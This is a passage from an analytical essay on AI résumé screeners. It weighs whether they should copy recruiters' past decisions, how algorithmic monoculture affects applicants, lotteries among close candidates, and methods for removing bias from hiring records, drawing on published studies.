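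Removing AI-recommended candidates from hiring data wouldn't necessarily leave a record free of the AI's influence. At Jobindex, the searches that recruiters made for themselves after seeing the algorithm's list had a different gender balance from searches made without it, although some of that difference may be because recruiters chose when to use the list. An employer that wants to know what its recruiters would decide alone needs decisions from before the AI was introduced, or new ones from recruiters who can't see its output. Glickman and Sharot's experiment suggests that the AI may still have some influence on even those new decisions.

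## Should a screener match the decisions people actually made?

Suppose an employer has a record of decisions its recruiters made without AI advice. The record reflects their prejudices and inconsistencies, but there are still serious arguments for matching the decisions.

One reason to match recruiters' past decisions is that the employer can check the match. An auditor can run the screener on a thousand past applications and measure how far its advance rates differ from the recruiters'. Nobody can do this for the decisions recruiters would have made with more time or less prejudice, because there is no record of them. A client can therefore catch a vendor that falsely promises a screener that matches the record, but has to partly trust a vendor that promises a debiased one.

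A screener's agreement with past decisions is easy to measure, but that doesn't make it a good goal. The program at St George's agreed closely with the selection panel's gradings, so the school could have shown an auditor excellent figures while it discriminated. It is still useful to measure how far a new screener departs from past decisions, and for which applicants, but that doesn't mean an employer should try to eliminate the difference.

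Recruiters also know things about jobs that nobody has written down. A recruiter who has filled the same coordinator job six times may have noticed that people leave when they can't stand arguing with suppliers, and may look for signs of patience that the job description doesn't mention. A model trained on this recruiter's decisions could learn that preference without anyone stating it.

But the model is given only the application, so whatever the recruiter learned from a phone call shows up in the data as unexplained variation. There is also little evidence that this extra knowledge improves decisions. The recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's study were right 55% of the time. Li and colleagues trained a model to imitate recruiters, and its scores were almost unrelated to who was later hired. However, both studies concern particular kinds of jobs, and Dawes found that experts know which factors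 matter, even if their weighting adds little. An employer could therefore ask its recruiters what they look for and test the answers against how well staff have done, instead of copying how often the recruiters said yes.

Another argument for matching past decisions is that departing from them gives the developer power over hiring. The developer has to decide what the recruiters should have done, and a vendor with hundreds of clients decides it for all of them. Employers already have some experience of having such choices made for them. The instruction-tuned models that Wang and colleagues tested favoured women over equally qualified men, though no employer had asked for that.

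Someone still has to choose which years, recruiters and rule to match. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor pymetrics built its screeners. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics' database. Clients influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. If a client chose 50 people hired by one manager, the model would reproduce much of that manager's taste, and nothing in the software would show that anyone had chosen it.

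These choices are narrower and easier to inspect than a developer's idea of a good hire. But a developer who knowingly copies a biased record has also made a value judgment, that it is acceptable for the bias to continue.

### What a decision reveals

Much of the appeal of distributional pluralism comes from opinion polls, where an answer is supposed to express what the respondent thinks. Sorensen and colleagues object to training methods that treat variation between people as noise, arguing that it reflects their different values. Hiring decisions are much harder to interpret. A rejection is some evidence that the recruiter saw little value in the application, but it may also reflect haste, habit, the manager's instructions, a shortage of interview slots or prejudice.

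Three departments could each advance 30% of the same kind of applicant for different reasons. In sales, only 30% of the recruiters consider these applicants good enough. In logistics, every recruiter does, but there are interview slots for only 30% of them. In finance, 60% of the recruiters would advance them after a careful reading, but half the time these recruiters skim the application, miss the important line and reject it.

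The three records look identical, and a screener that matched them would advance 30% everywhere. If logistics doubled its interview slots, its recruiters would advance 60%, but the screener would still advance 30%. In finance, the screener would reproduce the effects of skimming, even though time pressure doesn't affect software.

These influences are all realistic. Lerner and Bergman's recruiters read fast and seem to have followed diversity guidelines. The experiments with fictitious names show the effect of prejudice and stereotypes.

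Recruiters' decisions are influenced by more than their values, so inferring their values from those decisions can mislead. Economists' standard defence of such inferences is that actions are more reliable than words. Lerner and Bergman did find that recruiters' explanations are a poor guide to how they decide, but that doesn't remove the other influences on their decisions.

Another defence is that haste and slips cancel out over thousands of decisions. This works for a ranking but not for frequencies. Let $v$ be the share of recruiters who would advance an applicant if they applied their own standards carefully, and $e$ the share of decisions that come out the wrong way round by accident. The share of "advance" decisions in the record is then

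$$p = v(1-e) + (1-v)e$$

Suppose only 10% of recruiters would advance an applicant, and a fifth of all decisions are slips. The recorded share in favour will be 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 26%. More data would make the estimate of that 26% more precise, but wouldn't move it closer to 10%. For an applicant whom 90% would advance, the recorded share will be 74%. Because slips pull the shares towards one half, a screener that matches them will advance weak applicants too often and strong applicants too rarely.

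Recruiters' mistakes don't change how applicants are ranked as long as they are equally common for everyone and make up less than half of all decisions. If recruiters skim one group's applications more often and wrongly reject its strong members, the ranking becomes less accurate.

Forcing people to choose can also hide their indecision. When Dickerson and colleagues let participants flip a coin instead of choosing who should get a kidney, participants often did so. They argue that such indecision can be meaningful, reflecting conflicting values or a need for more thought. Without the coin option, it would be recorded as a preference for one of the patients. Similarly, a recruiter who wanted to ask for a reference first may have clicked "reject" because the form offered no better option.

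For these reasons, how often recruiters made a decision does not measure how many of them hold a particular value. An employer that matches the record out of respect for its recruiters' values may instead be copying decisions that were shaped by their workload.

### Simulating recruiters and judging applicants

Much of the demand for models that match human answers comes from researchers who want to simulate people. An employer could similarly use a model that accurately reproduces its recruiters' decisions. It could test whether a new job advertisement would change who gets through, or run 5,000 old applications under different names and look for a gap in pass rates.

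For such purposes the copy should include the recruiters' bias, because an unbiased copy would wrongly make them look fair. No applicant loses an interview because of bias in the simulation. The copy should also match how often recruiters make each decision. If the employer wants to know how many applicants would get through next month, a model that always gives the majority decision would mislead it.

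Applicants in a live screen have an interest in a fair assessment, whatever a typical recruiter would decide, and the screener's users aren't trying to predict that decision. Sorensen and colleagues concede that matching human answers has drawbacks, such as reproducing harmful answers in proportion to how often people give them and adding randomness where control matters. These drawbacks do little damage in a simulation but affect real people in a live screen. The same software can simulate recruiters or screen applicants, so an employer that builds a copy of its recruiters for an audit needs to keep it away from incoming applications.

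### The case for variety

The best argument for matching the decisions people actually made is that those decisions vary. An applicant whom one recruiter rejects can try another, who may accept them. If one model replaces all the recruiters and always gives the same answer, those second chances disappear. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture.

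Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, explain why this might wrong the applicant. They imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that this arbitrary rule alone doesn't wrong anyone, unless the applicant has some further claim, for instance if the employer had announced other criteria. Private employers have no general duty to choose sensibly, and the rule mostly harms the firm's interests.

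If one algorithm replaces a thousand managers and applies its shoelace rule to all their applicants, a person with the wrong shoelaces loses access to a large part of the labour market. Creel and Hellman call this systemic exclusion. A harm that serious needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule doesn't have. Ordinary fairness tests can miss the problem, because an algorithm can treat men and women equally on average while misjudging the same individuals at every firm.

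In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2024), Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place that people must pass through to reach other opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and few can avoid it. Jain and colleagues argue that society should loosen severe bottlenecks even when the test that creates them is legitimate, because a perfectly accurate test of one talent would still shut out people with other talents.

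They then ask what needs to be plural. It could be the technical components of the algorithms, the criteria, the decision processes, the organisations that decide, or the opportunities that different kinds of people get. They conclude that only the last is valuable in itself. They imagine a rich society with a single algorithm that gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. This society has one decision-maker and one criterion, yet nearly everyone has several chances. Conversely, having a hundred different algorithms doesn't help if they all choose the same people.

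This weakens the case for copying human decisions. If Jain and colleagues are right, the variety in those decisions is valuable because it spreads chances around, and another method that spreads them equally well would do as much good.

### Can a better algorithm lead to worse hires?

Monoculture may also harm employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analyse two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking if both use it.

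Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can hire worse people overall if both replace their recruiters with a more accurate algorithm, even though each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does. Under two conditions on how the rankings err, such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy.

This can happen, for example, with three candidates, one excellent and two equally mediocre. A recruiter ranks the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. When the excellent candidate isn't first, they are equally likely to come second or third. The order of the other two is random.

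If both firms use the algorithm, one of them gets the excellent candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person in the top two, which happens 80% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the figure is just over 81%, because the second recruiter often catches the first one's mistake. But a firm that switches to the algorithm alone raises its chance of getting the excellent candidate from 40.6% to 47.5%. The other firm's chance falls to 37.5%, and it can raise that to 40% by switching too, which leaves both firms slightly below the 40.6% they started with.

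Independent draws from a faithful model of the recruiters would preserve the benefit of a second look, at least where recruiters judge from the application alone. But that benefit may be small, and in the example it disappears once the algorithm puts the excellent candidate first more than 62.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much value a hiring market with shared advice can lose. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such a market, but leaves the question open for other models of monoculture. So a shared algorithm that is much better than their recruiters is probably worth having for employers, and the main argument for variety is its effect on applicants.

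### Ten employers

Suppose everyone in two equally large groups, A and B, applies to the same ten employers. As in the earlier example, the groups are equally qualified, but recruiters advance 60% of A and 45% of B. If each employer independently advances an applicant with probability $p$, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is $(1-p)^{10}$.

| How the ten employers screen | Share of A with ten rejections | Share of B with ten rejections |
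|---|---|---|
| One fixed model that rejects half of each group | 50% | 50% |
| Separate draws at even odds | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Separate draws at the recruiters' rates | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| Separate draws at 52.5% for everyone | 0.06% | 0.06% |

If the employers all use one fixed model, half of the applicants never get an interview, however many of these employers they try. If each employer instead makes a separate random draw at the recruiters' rates, nearly everyone gets an interview somewhere. Both groups do much better, but members of B are about 24 times as likely as members of A to be rejected by all ten employers. This is because the bias compounds with every application. B's chance of rejection at one employer is 1.375 times A's (0.55 divided by 0.40), and 1.375 to the tenth power is about 24.

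The ratio makes the harm look larger than it is, since even in B only about one person in 400 gets no interviews. For most people in B, it matters more that they get 4.5 interviews on average while members of A get six, and drawing separately at each employer doesn't narrow that gap.

The last row shows that variety doesn't depend on the recruiters' rates. If every applicant has a 52.5% chance of an interview with each employer, the employers interview as many people as before, and only about one person in 1,700 is shut out, whichever group they belong to.

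Real employers advance fewer people, so variety can help less. At the contact rates that Kline and colleagues measured, 25.1% for white and 23.0% for Black applicants, ten independent applications would leave 5.6% of white applicants and 7.3% of Black applicants without a reply. If ten firms each rejected 95% of applicants, about 60% of people would be rejected by all ten even if the decisions were purely random.

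Each employer also has to draw separately. If a vendor drew once for each applicant, stored the answer and sent it to all ten clients, the sampling rule would produce the same exclusion as a fixed model. This could happen by accident, because vendors have good reasons to reuse data. Pymetrics, for example, stored applicants' results from its assessment games and reused them for any application within 330 days.

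### How similar are the screeners employers use?

The ten-employer example compares identical decisions with independent ones. In practice, employers use a mixture of products, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that this gives applicants less variety than one would expect. They compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

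Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for each of 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been rightly rejected because they were unsuitable for the job. But firms' decisions are evidently far from independent even when they buy software from different vendors.

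The newest models in that résumé test date from 2024. Bone and colleagues found similar results with ten models released in 2025 or later. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant over a rival less than half the time. This was true of 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. The models' shared bias against older applicants explains the difference.

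Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' recommendations on 4.2 million applications from real applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. Both rates are higher than independent decisions would have produced, though the 4% is only about 20 of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions.

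Very few people would be rejected by every model. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 495 pymetrics models on 939 of the applicants, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people apply to a limited range of jobs, which raises their risk of being rejected everywhere. In a simulation where applicants chose among jobs connected to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

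Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Kline and colleagues' experiment and found that repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. They suggest that the excess in their own data may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening. This comparison probably favours human recruiters, because the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, which left employers little to agree about. Real applicants differ in quality, and independent recruiters would also reject a weak candidate repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of quality, so they can't tell how much of the repeated rejection was deserved.

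An interview also doesn't guarantee a job. When Kim and colleagues extended their simulation to 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs, half the applicants went without a job under any system. Using different models could change which applicants missed out, but not how many. Monoculture helped some applicants as well as hurting others. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better, because the favourites received several offers and could choose.

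Independent decisions also favor people who can send more applications. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who sent one when choices were random, but only about twice as likely with a shared model. People with caring duties or a full-time job may not have time to send 30, so independent decisions can put them at a disadvantage that the ten-employer example leaves out.

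### Drawing lots among close candidates

Creel and Hellman propose deliberately introducing some randomness, as do Jain and colleagues. An employer can advance applicants who are clearly above the cut-off, reject those clearly below it, and draw lots with equal odds only among those its screener can't reliably tell apart.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each employer can interview half of the applicants. Each one interviews everyone above 65, rejects everyone below 35 and holds a lottery that gives the rest a 50% chance. If ten employers use the same scores but hold separate lotteries, nearly everyone in the middle gets an interview somewhere. About 35% of applicants are rejected everywhere, compared with 50% if every employer used a fixed cut-off of 50. The lottery is only a partial remedy for monoculture because it doesn't help applicants who score below 35.

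The worse the screener is, the wider the middle band should be. An employer using a model as unstable as the GPT models that Ul Haq and colleagues tested is already running a lottery around the cut-off, with odds it didn't choose. If the scores also predict performance poorly, the band should be wider still.

A lottery with equal odds adds no bias, but it doesn't remove bias already in the scores. Suppose groups A and B are equally qualified and the screener takes ten points off every score in B. With a fixed cut-off at 50, half of A and 40% of B advance. With the lottery, 35% of A advance directly and 15% through the draw, compared with 25% and 15% of B, so the gap is still ten percentage points. Adding a lottery to a score that imitates biased recruiters would therefore pass on their bias. An employer who wants variety without that bias needs a fair score first.

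One objection to lotteries in hiring is that anyone who is denied something important is owed at least some reason. Creel and Hellman reply that an employer can have a reason for using a lottery, such as believing it is the fairest way to share scarce places. The applicant may disagree with this view of fairness but can understand it. The reply is more convincing for a draw among close candidates than for one among all applicants, because the close candidates have already been judged on merit.

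An employer may object that a random draw will sometimes reject the better candidate. Jain and colleagues answer that randomising within the limits of what the screener can predict does not lower the expected quality of hires. That is strictly true only if the scores contain no information about the people in the band. If someone with 60 points is on average slightly better than someone with 40, the draw slightly lowers the expected quality of hires, and lowers it more as the band widens. Firms that compete for the same people may recover some of this loss through the independence that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe.

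Lotteries also make rejections less informative. Creel and Hellman write that an explanation can help keep out forbidden criteria such as race, show applicants what to improve, and let them correct false information. Someone who loses a draw learns nothing about how to improve. The employer can still disclose the score and the limits of the band so the applicant can challenge both. The employer would also have to show that it held the draw only once, since a manager who disliked the result could otherwise repeat the draw until a favourite won.

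Finally, some people object to leaving a person's livelihood to chance, and that objection applies to the sampling rule too. In the example, the rule gives a member of B a lower chance of being selected than an equally qualified member of A. Even someone who accepts lotteries in hiring needs a reason for making those chances unequal, and past recruiters' unequal treatment of the groups is not such a reason.

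## Can the bias be taken out of the record before a model copies it?

An employer that wants a screener to follow its recruiters' judgment without their prejudice has to change the record, the model or what the model predicts. Each method depends on an assumption about how the bias arose, and a hiring record rarely contains enough information to check that assumption.

In the earlier example, recruiters advanced 60% of group A and 45% of group B. With 500 applicants in each group, that is 300 people from A and 225 from B, or 525 in all. The example assumes the groups are equally qualified, so the debiased target should have the same rate for both. An employer with a real record wouldn't know whether its groups were equally qualified.

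### Hiding the group

The simplest method is to delete the applicant's name, sex, date of birth and anything else that reveals their group before training. This works only if no proxies remain, as the sports club example showed. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of proxies, including names and spoken languages in CVs, and voice and appearance in video interviews.

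Dealing with one such feature at a time may achieve little. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a method for correcting biased labels and tests it on photographs of faces that annotators had labelled inconsistently. Correcting for the bias linked to three attributes together worked much better than correcting for one, because the other two still carried information about the group when only one was corrected.

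An employer that deletes every proxy for group membership also loses information it needs. A second language may reveal where an applicant's family comes from, but it is also a qualification for a job with foreign customers. The employer still has to keep data on applicants' groups somewhere, because it can't measure the gap between groups without that data.

### Setting both groups to a common rate

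The employer can use applicants' group membership, instead of hiding it, to give A and B the same advance rate, and can choose from many possible rates.

| Common rate | Advanced in total | Change from the record |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 75 more from B |
| 45% | 450 | 75 fewer from A |
| 52.5% | 525 | About 37 fewer from A and 37 more from B |

All three rates remove the gap, so "remove the bias" could mean using any of them. If the recruiters judged A properly and marked B down, the right rate is 60%. If they judged B properly and were too generous to A, it is 45%. If the firm has exactly 525 interview slots, only 52.5% is feasible. Neither the record nor a correspondence experiment shows which of these is true. The experiment measures the difference in how recruiters respond to two names, not how they would treat an applicant whose group didn't matter to them.

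Equalizing downward takes interviews from 75 members of A and gives none to B, although B's candidates will face less competition later. Equalizing upward harms no applicant directly, but the firm has to hold 75 more interviews.

Advancing both groups at the same rate is also correct only if they are equally qualified. If fair recruiters would have advanced 60% of A and 50% of B, equal rates would overcorrect by ten percentage points. Even if the rate is right, the employer has to decide which applicants from B get the additional places. If it takes the next 75 in the recruiters' ranking, it relies on the judgment it is trying to correct.

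### Reweighting the examples

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) propose changing how much each past decision counts in training, without changing the decisions themselves. They assume the recorded decisions are biased versions of unbiased ones that satisfy a fairness rule the developer has chosen in advance. They also assume the people who made the decisions tried to be accurate, so the record is as close to the unbiased decisions as their bias allowed.

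If the fairness rule is equal advance rates, these assumptions lead to a simple relation for the members of a group:

$$\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{1-p_{\text{true}}} = w \times \frac{p_{\text{record}}}{1-p_{\text{record}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{record}}$ is the chance of "advance" for a given kind of applicant in the record, $p_{\text{true}}$ is the chance without bias, and $w$ is the same for everyone in the group. A model trained with each "advance" counting $w$ times as much as each "reject" will learn the unbiased chances. To raise B's "advance" rate to 60%, $w$ has to be 1.83. The 225 "advance" decisions then count as 412.5, which is 60% of the total once the 275 rejections are added.

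The algorithm trains a model, compares the advance rate of each protected group with the overall rate, then adjusts the weights and retrains until the rates match. The developer has to list the protected groups, and in this example the list determines the result. If it contains only B, the algorithm raises B's rate to 60% and the model advances 600 people. If it contains only A, A's rate falls to 45% and the model advances 450. If it contains both, both rates end up at about 52.6%. A developer could therefore make the choice in the table above without realising it, by filling in this setting.

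Jiang and Nachum tested the method on images of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random fifth of the training images to "2". An ordinary model trained on the altered labels classified 88.2% of new digits correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the correct labels. But the researchers had given the algorithm the proportion of digits that should be 2s, one tenth. An employer has no such figure for the share of applicants who deserved to advance.

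Reweighting can also get the group's average rate right but individuals' chances wrong. Suppose fair recruiters would advance 80% of B's stronger half and 40% of its weaker half, but a quarter of the recruiters reject everyone from B. The record then shows rates of 60% and 30%. Reweighting the record to bring B's average up to the fair 60% produces rates of about 75% and 45%, so the stronger applicants' chances are still too low and the weaker ones' are now too high. The method fails here because the prejudiced recruiters weren't trying to judge B's applicants accurately.

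*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses a different kind of bias, in which some deserving members of one group receive the wrong label at random. Under certain conditions, developers can still recover the best possible classifier by reweighting that group until its share of positive labels matches the other group's. They can also do so by imposing equal opportunity, a rule that deserving members of both groups must have the same chance of being selected.

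A stricter fairness rule can do worse when the labels are wrong. Equalized odds also requires the same error rate among undeserving applicants, but the biased record marks some deserving applicants in B "reject". When a perfect screener advances them, it appears to make mistakes in B that it doesn't make in A, so it violates the rule.

### Measuring the bias in one's own firm

Reweighting depends on an assumption about what unbiased decisions would look like. An employer could instead measure its recruiters' bias by adding fictitious applications to their ordinary work, with names assigned at random as in a correspondence experiment. If the names lowered the chances of B's applicants by 15 points, the employer would add 15 points to the chances its model estimates for B.

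This method relies more than the others on evidence about the recruiters themselves, but measuring their bias precisely takes many fictitious applications. Even with 500 applications under each kind of name and advance rates of 60% and 45%, the margin of error on the gap is about six percentage points either way. Among 500 real applicants from B, the correction could therefore result in 30 too many or too few interviews.

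The penalty must also be the same for real applicants as for the invented ones. In an experiment with US car businesses, Bohren, Hull and Imas (*Systemic Discrimination*, 2024) found that the penalty depended heavily on work experience. They chose these firms because Kline and colleagues had found particularly large racial gaps there. Applicants with white names received callbacks more often than those with Black names, by 13 percentage points among those with no work experience and by four points among those with one earlier job. If an employer tested its recruiters only with experienced applicants, it would add back four points for all Black applicants, leaving those with no experience nine points short.

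### Which differences count as bias?

A test with random names measures only the direct effect of the applicant's group, the difference it makes when everything else on the application stays the same. But earlier discrimination may have changed what is on the application. An applicant whom employers turned away from a first job because of race has less experience to list when applying for a later one. Bohren and colleagues call this indirect effect systemic discrimination.

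They estimated the size of the indirect discrimination for the same car businesses. Having one earlier job raised the callback rate by ten percentage points. They combined this figure with the discrimination against beginners, the number of local openings and a survey of hiring managers about how often a callback leads to a job. By this estimate, roughly half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring was indirect. Nobody followed real applicants from one job to the next, but the estimate suggests that a firm that measures only direct discrimination could miss a great deal.

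In a second experiment, Bohren and colleagues used a language model to write recommendation letters for otherwise identical men and women. The wording differed by sex, as earlier research had found in letters written by people. Hiring managers then assessed three sets of applications: men with the men's letters, women with the men's letters, and women with the women's letters. They assigned the first set 21% higher wages than the third. They assigned no significantly different wages to the first two sets, which differed only in the applicant's name. A recruiter could therefore treat men and women with the same letter equally and still pass on a disadvantage that began with the letter.

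Correcting for indirect effects can change who gets the interview. Suppose Anna, from group A, scores 40 for education and skills and 10 for an earlier job, a total of 50. Beth, from group B, scores 48 for education and skills and has never had a job in the field. The recruiters take 4 points off because of her group, which leaves 44. Removing the direct effect restores those 4 points, but Anna still leads by 50 to 48.

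Suppose that 70% of people in A with this kind of education have already had a first job, compared with 40% in B, and that discrimination explains the entire difference. Of every 100 such people in B, 60 have not had a job, and 30 of those 60 would have had one if employers had treated them like members of A. Beth has therefore lost five of the ten points on average, and restoring them puts her ahead by 53 to 50.

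Defining bias as a difference between equally qualified groups doesn't settle which ranking to use, because the disagreement is about whether the two women are equally qualified. The answer depends largely on why experience matters. If experience is mainly evidence of ability, lacking it is weaker evidence of low ability for Beth than for a member of A, so the correction makes the assessment more accurate. If people learn the work by doing it, Beth would start with less skill, and the employer would bear the loss caused by others' discrimination.

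Some would say the employer should make up for the earlier wrong anyway, since otherwise every firm can pass it on while treating applicants "equally". Others would say a firm is responsible for its own conduct and can't know whether Beth is one of the 30 who lost a job or one of the 30 who would never have had one. That argument is harder to defend if the same firm rejected her the first time. Similar questions arise about schools and about career gaps for childcare. Researchers can't answer them with Bohren and colleagues' method, because it requires them to choose which earlier decisions to include.

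### Constraining the model's choices

A developer can also leave the record alone and require the model to be as accurate as possible while keeping the groups' advance rates within a set distance of each other. The same limit applies whether a gap comes from prejudice, the effects of earlier discrimination or real differences in qualifications.

Developers often take the limit from a guideline used by US regulators, who look more closely when one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's. The recruiters in the example don't meet this guideline, because 45% is three quarters of 60%. A model could meet it by advancing 15 more people from B, which would raise B's rate to 48% but still leave a 12-point gap between equally qualified groups.

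Real screening tools have had trouble meeting even this limit. Pymetrics screened applicants with games that don't openly contain demographic information, and it aimed to remove bias from every model it built. Across all applications, it recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, well within the limit. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant gap against Black applicants that exceeded the limit. About a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to these positions. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the exact figures are uncertain. One likely reason for the failures is that a developer can enforce a limit only on the people in its own data, while each vacancy attracts different applicants.

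Limiting the model's answers also does not correct the mistakes in the record. If recruiters rejected strong members of B, the model still learns from those decisions which members of B to prefer. *GFLC* (2025) cites experiments in which enforcing equal rates on faulty labels made predictions less accurate for groups whose labels were correct. Some methods designed for fairness became more biased than ordinary ones.

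*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) tries to find the faulty labels themselves. It calculates which training examples contributed most to a model's mistakes and flags them as possibly mislabelled. But the developer needs test cases with reliable answers to recognise those mistakes, and an employer whose recruiters were biased may not have any.

### Predicting a later outcome

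The remaining method trains the model to predict a later outcome, such as success in an interview, a performance rating or length of service, instead of the recruiters' decision. It assumes that the outcome measures what the employer wants, that it does so equally well for both groups, and that the people with recorded outcomes are representative of those without.

The last assumption is doubtful because of selective labels. In the example, the firm can learn the outcomes for at most 525 of the 1,000 applicants. Outcomes are missing for the other 200 members of A and 275 members of B. If the recruiters had information that isn't in the data, a model can misjudge a whole group, as in bias reversal.

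The outcome may be biased too. Fabris and colleagues report that stereotypes about competence can lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. Managers may also give better ratings to people they get on with, which disadvantages minority employees if few managers share their background. Interview scores can be biased in the same ways. Even length of service, which seems more objective, can reflect discrimination, because a long commute can make a job less satisfying and housing discrimination has influenced who lives far from work. If groups A and B work equally well but supervisors rate 70% of A and 60% of B as good, a model trained on the ratings will learn the ten-point gap as if it were a real difference in performance.

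### Hiring as exploration

Li and colleagues ran the most thorough test of outcome-based screening, using applications to one firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. The firm interviewed 2,617 of the 48,719 people who applied in the first two years, and the models learned only from those interviews. The models then selected from the 39,947 applications that followed. The outcome was whether an interviewed applicant received and accepted an offer.

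Their first algorithm used supervised learning, the usual approach. It estimated each applicant's chance of being hired from the outcomes of earlier interviews and selected those with the best chances. The second algorithm also explored. It gave each applicant the score

$$\text{score} = \text{estimated chance} + 1.96 \times \text{uncertainty}$$

where the uncertainty is larger for people who differ from those the algorithm has already learned about. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated chance of 10%, with an uncertainty of one point for the first and five for the second. They score about 12 and 20, so the algorithm interviews the second. If that person does well, it raises its estimate for similar applicants, and if not, it lowers it. Both algorithms updated their estimates after every hundred applicants and selected as many people as the recruiters had.

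| Who selects | Share of those selected who would be hired | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised algorithm | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The firm was about three times as likely to hire the people either algorithm chose as those its recruiters chose. The supervised algorithm more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic candidates among those selected; they made up 13% of applicants. The exploring algorithm more than doubled that share, although Li and colleagues had given it no diversity goal. The recruiters evidently could have found candidates who were both more diverse and, by the firm's own standard, better.

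The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because recruiters never interviewed many of the people the algorithms picked. Li and colleagues estimated the missing results from similar applicants who were interviewed. If recruiters interviewed only one in ten applicants of a certain kind, that person's result counted for all ten. This method is valid if the recruiters had no additional information about whom to interview. That assumption is plausible, because they saw only a standardised file and did not speak to applicants before choosing.

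Li and colleagues could also test whether recruiters had been picking up hidden signs of quality, because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random. The more lenient recruiters granted about 50% more interviews than the stricter ones. If recruiters had been picking up such signs, the stricter ones' candidates should have done better in the interviews, but they didn't.

The results don't depend only on this adjustment. Li and colleagues also compared the supervised algorithm with the model that imitated the recruiters, using only applicants who got interviews. Where the two disagreed, the firm hired 17 to 20% of the applicants favoured by the supervised algorithm and 5 to 8% of those favoured by the imitation model.

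The study can't show whether the firm's hiring decisions were fair. Black and Hispanic candidates made up about 9% of interviewees in the test period but under 5% of all hires, so they seem to have been hired after interviews only about half as often as others. The interviewers may have marked them down, or more of them may have declined offers. Either way, the supervised algorithm would have learned to avoid selecting them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' discretion may bias both hiring outcomes and performance ratings.

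Exploration corrects a lack of evidence about a group, but it does not correct prejudice in the evidence. In one simulation, Li and colleagues made Black applicants steadily more successful, and the exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the supervised one. When the researchers made minority applicants less successful, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced the number it selected. It would presumably do the same if the applicants were just as good but the interviewers had become more prejudiced.

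The study also tried two of the simpler methods. One was to hide race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring algorithm, which reduced the Black and Hispanic share from 24% to 14%, with only a small loss of quality. The share of Asian candidates rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%. Asian applicants were the largest group, so the algorithm had treated being Asian as common. Without that information, it treated them as unusual because of their less common studies and jobs. An employer that hides these characteristics may shift places between groups in ways it didn't expect.

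When the supervised algorithm had to meet quotas that matched the applicant pool, its hiring rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. Li and colleagues attribute this to timing. The quota applied to each batch of a hundred applicants, so the algorithm had to select about one Black or Hispanic candidate per batch, whether the batch contained several strong ones or none. The exploring algorithm selected more Black and Hispanic candidates overall but could choose when to select them. The result is therefore evidence against rigid quotas in rolling recruitment, but little evidence that selecting more diverse candidates lowers the hiring rate. Quotas and other corrections based on group membership can also face legal challenges.

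### Does the screener pick the better applicant?

Any of these methods might close the gap between A and B and still produce a useless screener. A screener that advances a random 52.5% of each group treats the groups equally but ignores every qualification. It lacks validity, which *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines as responding to relevant qualifications and ignoring everything else.

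The researchers tested this without relying on recruiters' opinions. They generated résumés that met exactly the requirements stated in real job advertisements, then made a stronger version of each by adding one to three preferred qualifications, or a weaker one by removing one to three required ones. The stronger résumé in each pair had everything the weaker one had and more, so the right answer was clear. Nine language models from 2024 and 2025 compared the pairs and could abstain if they found no difference.

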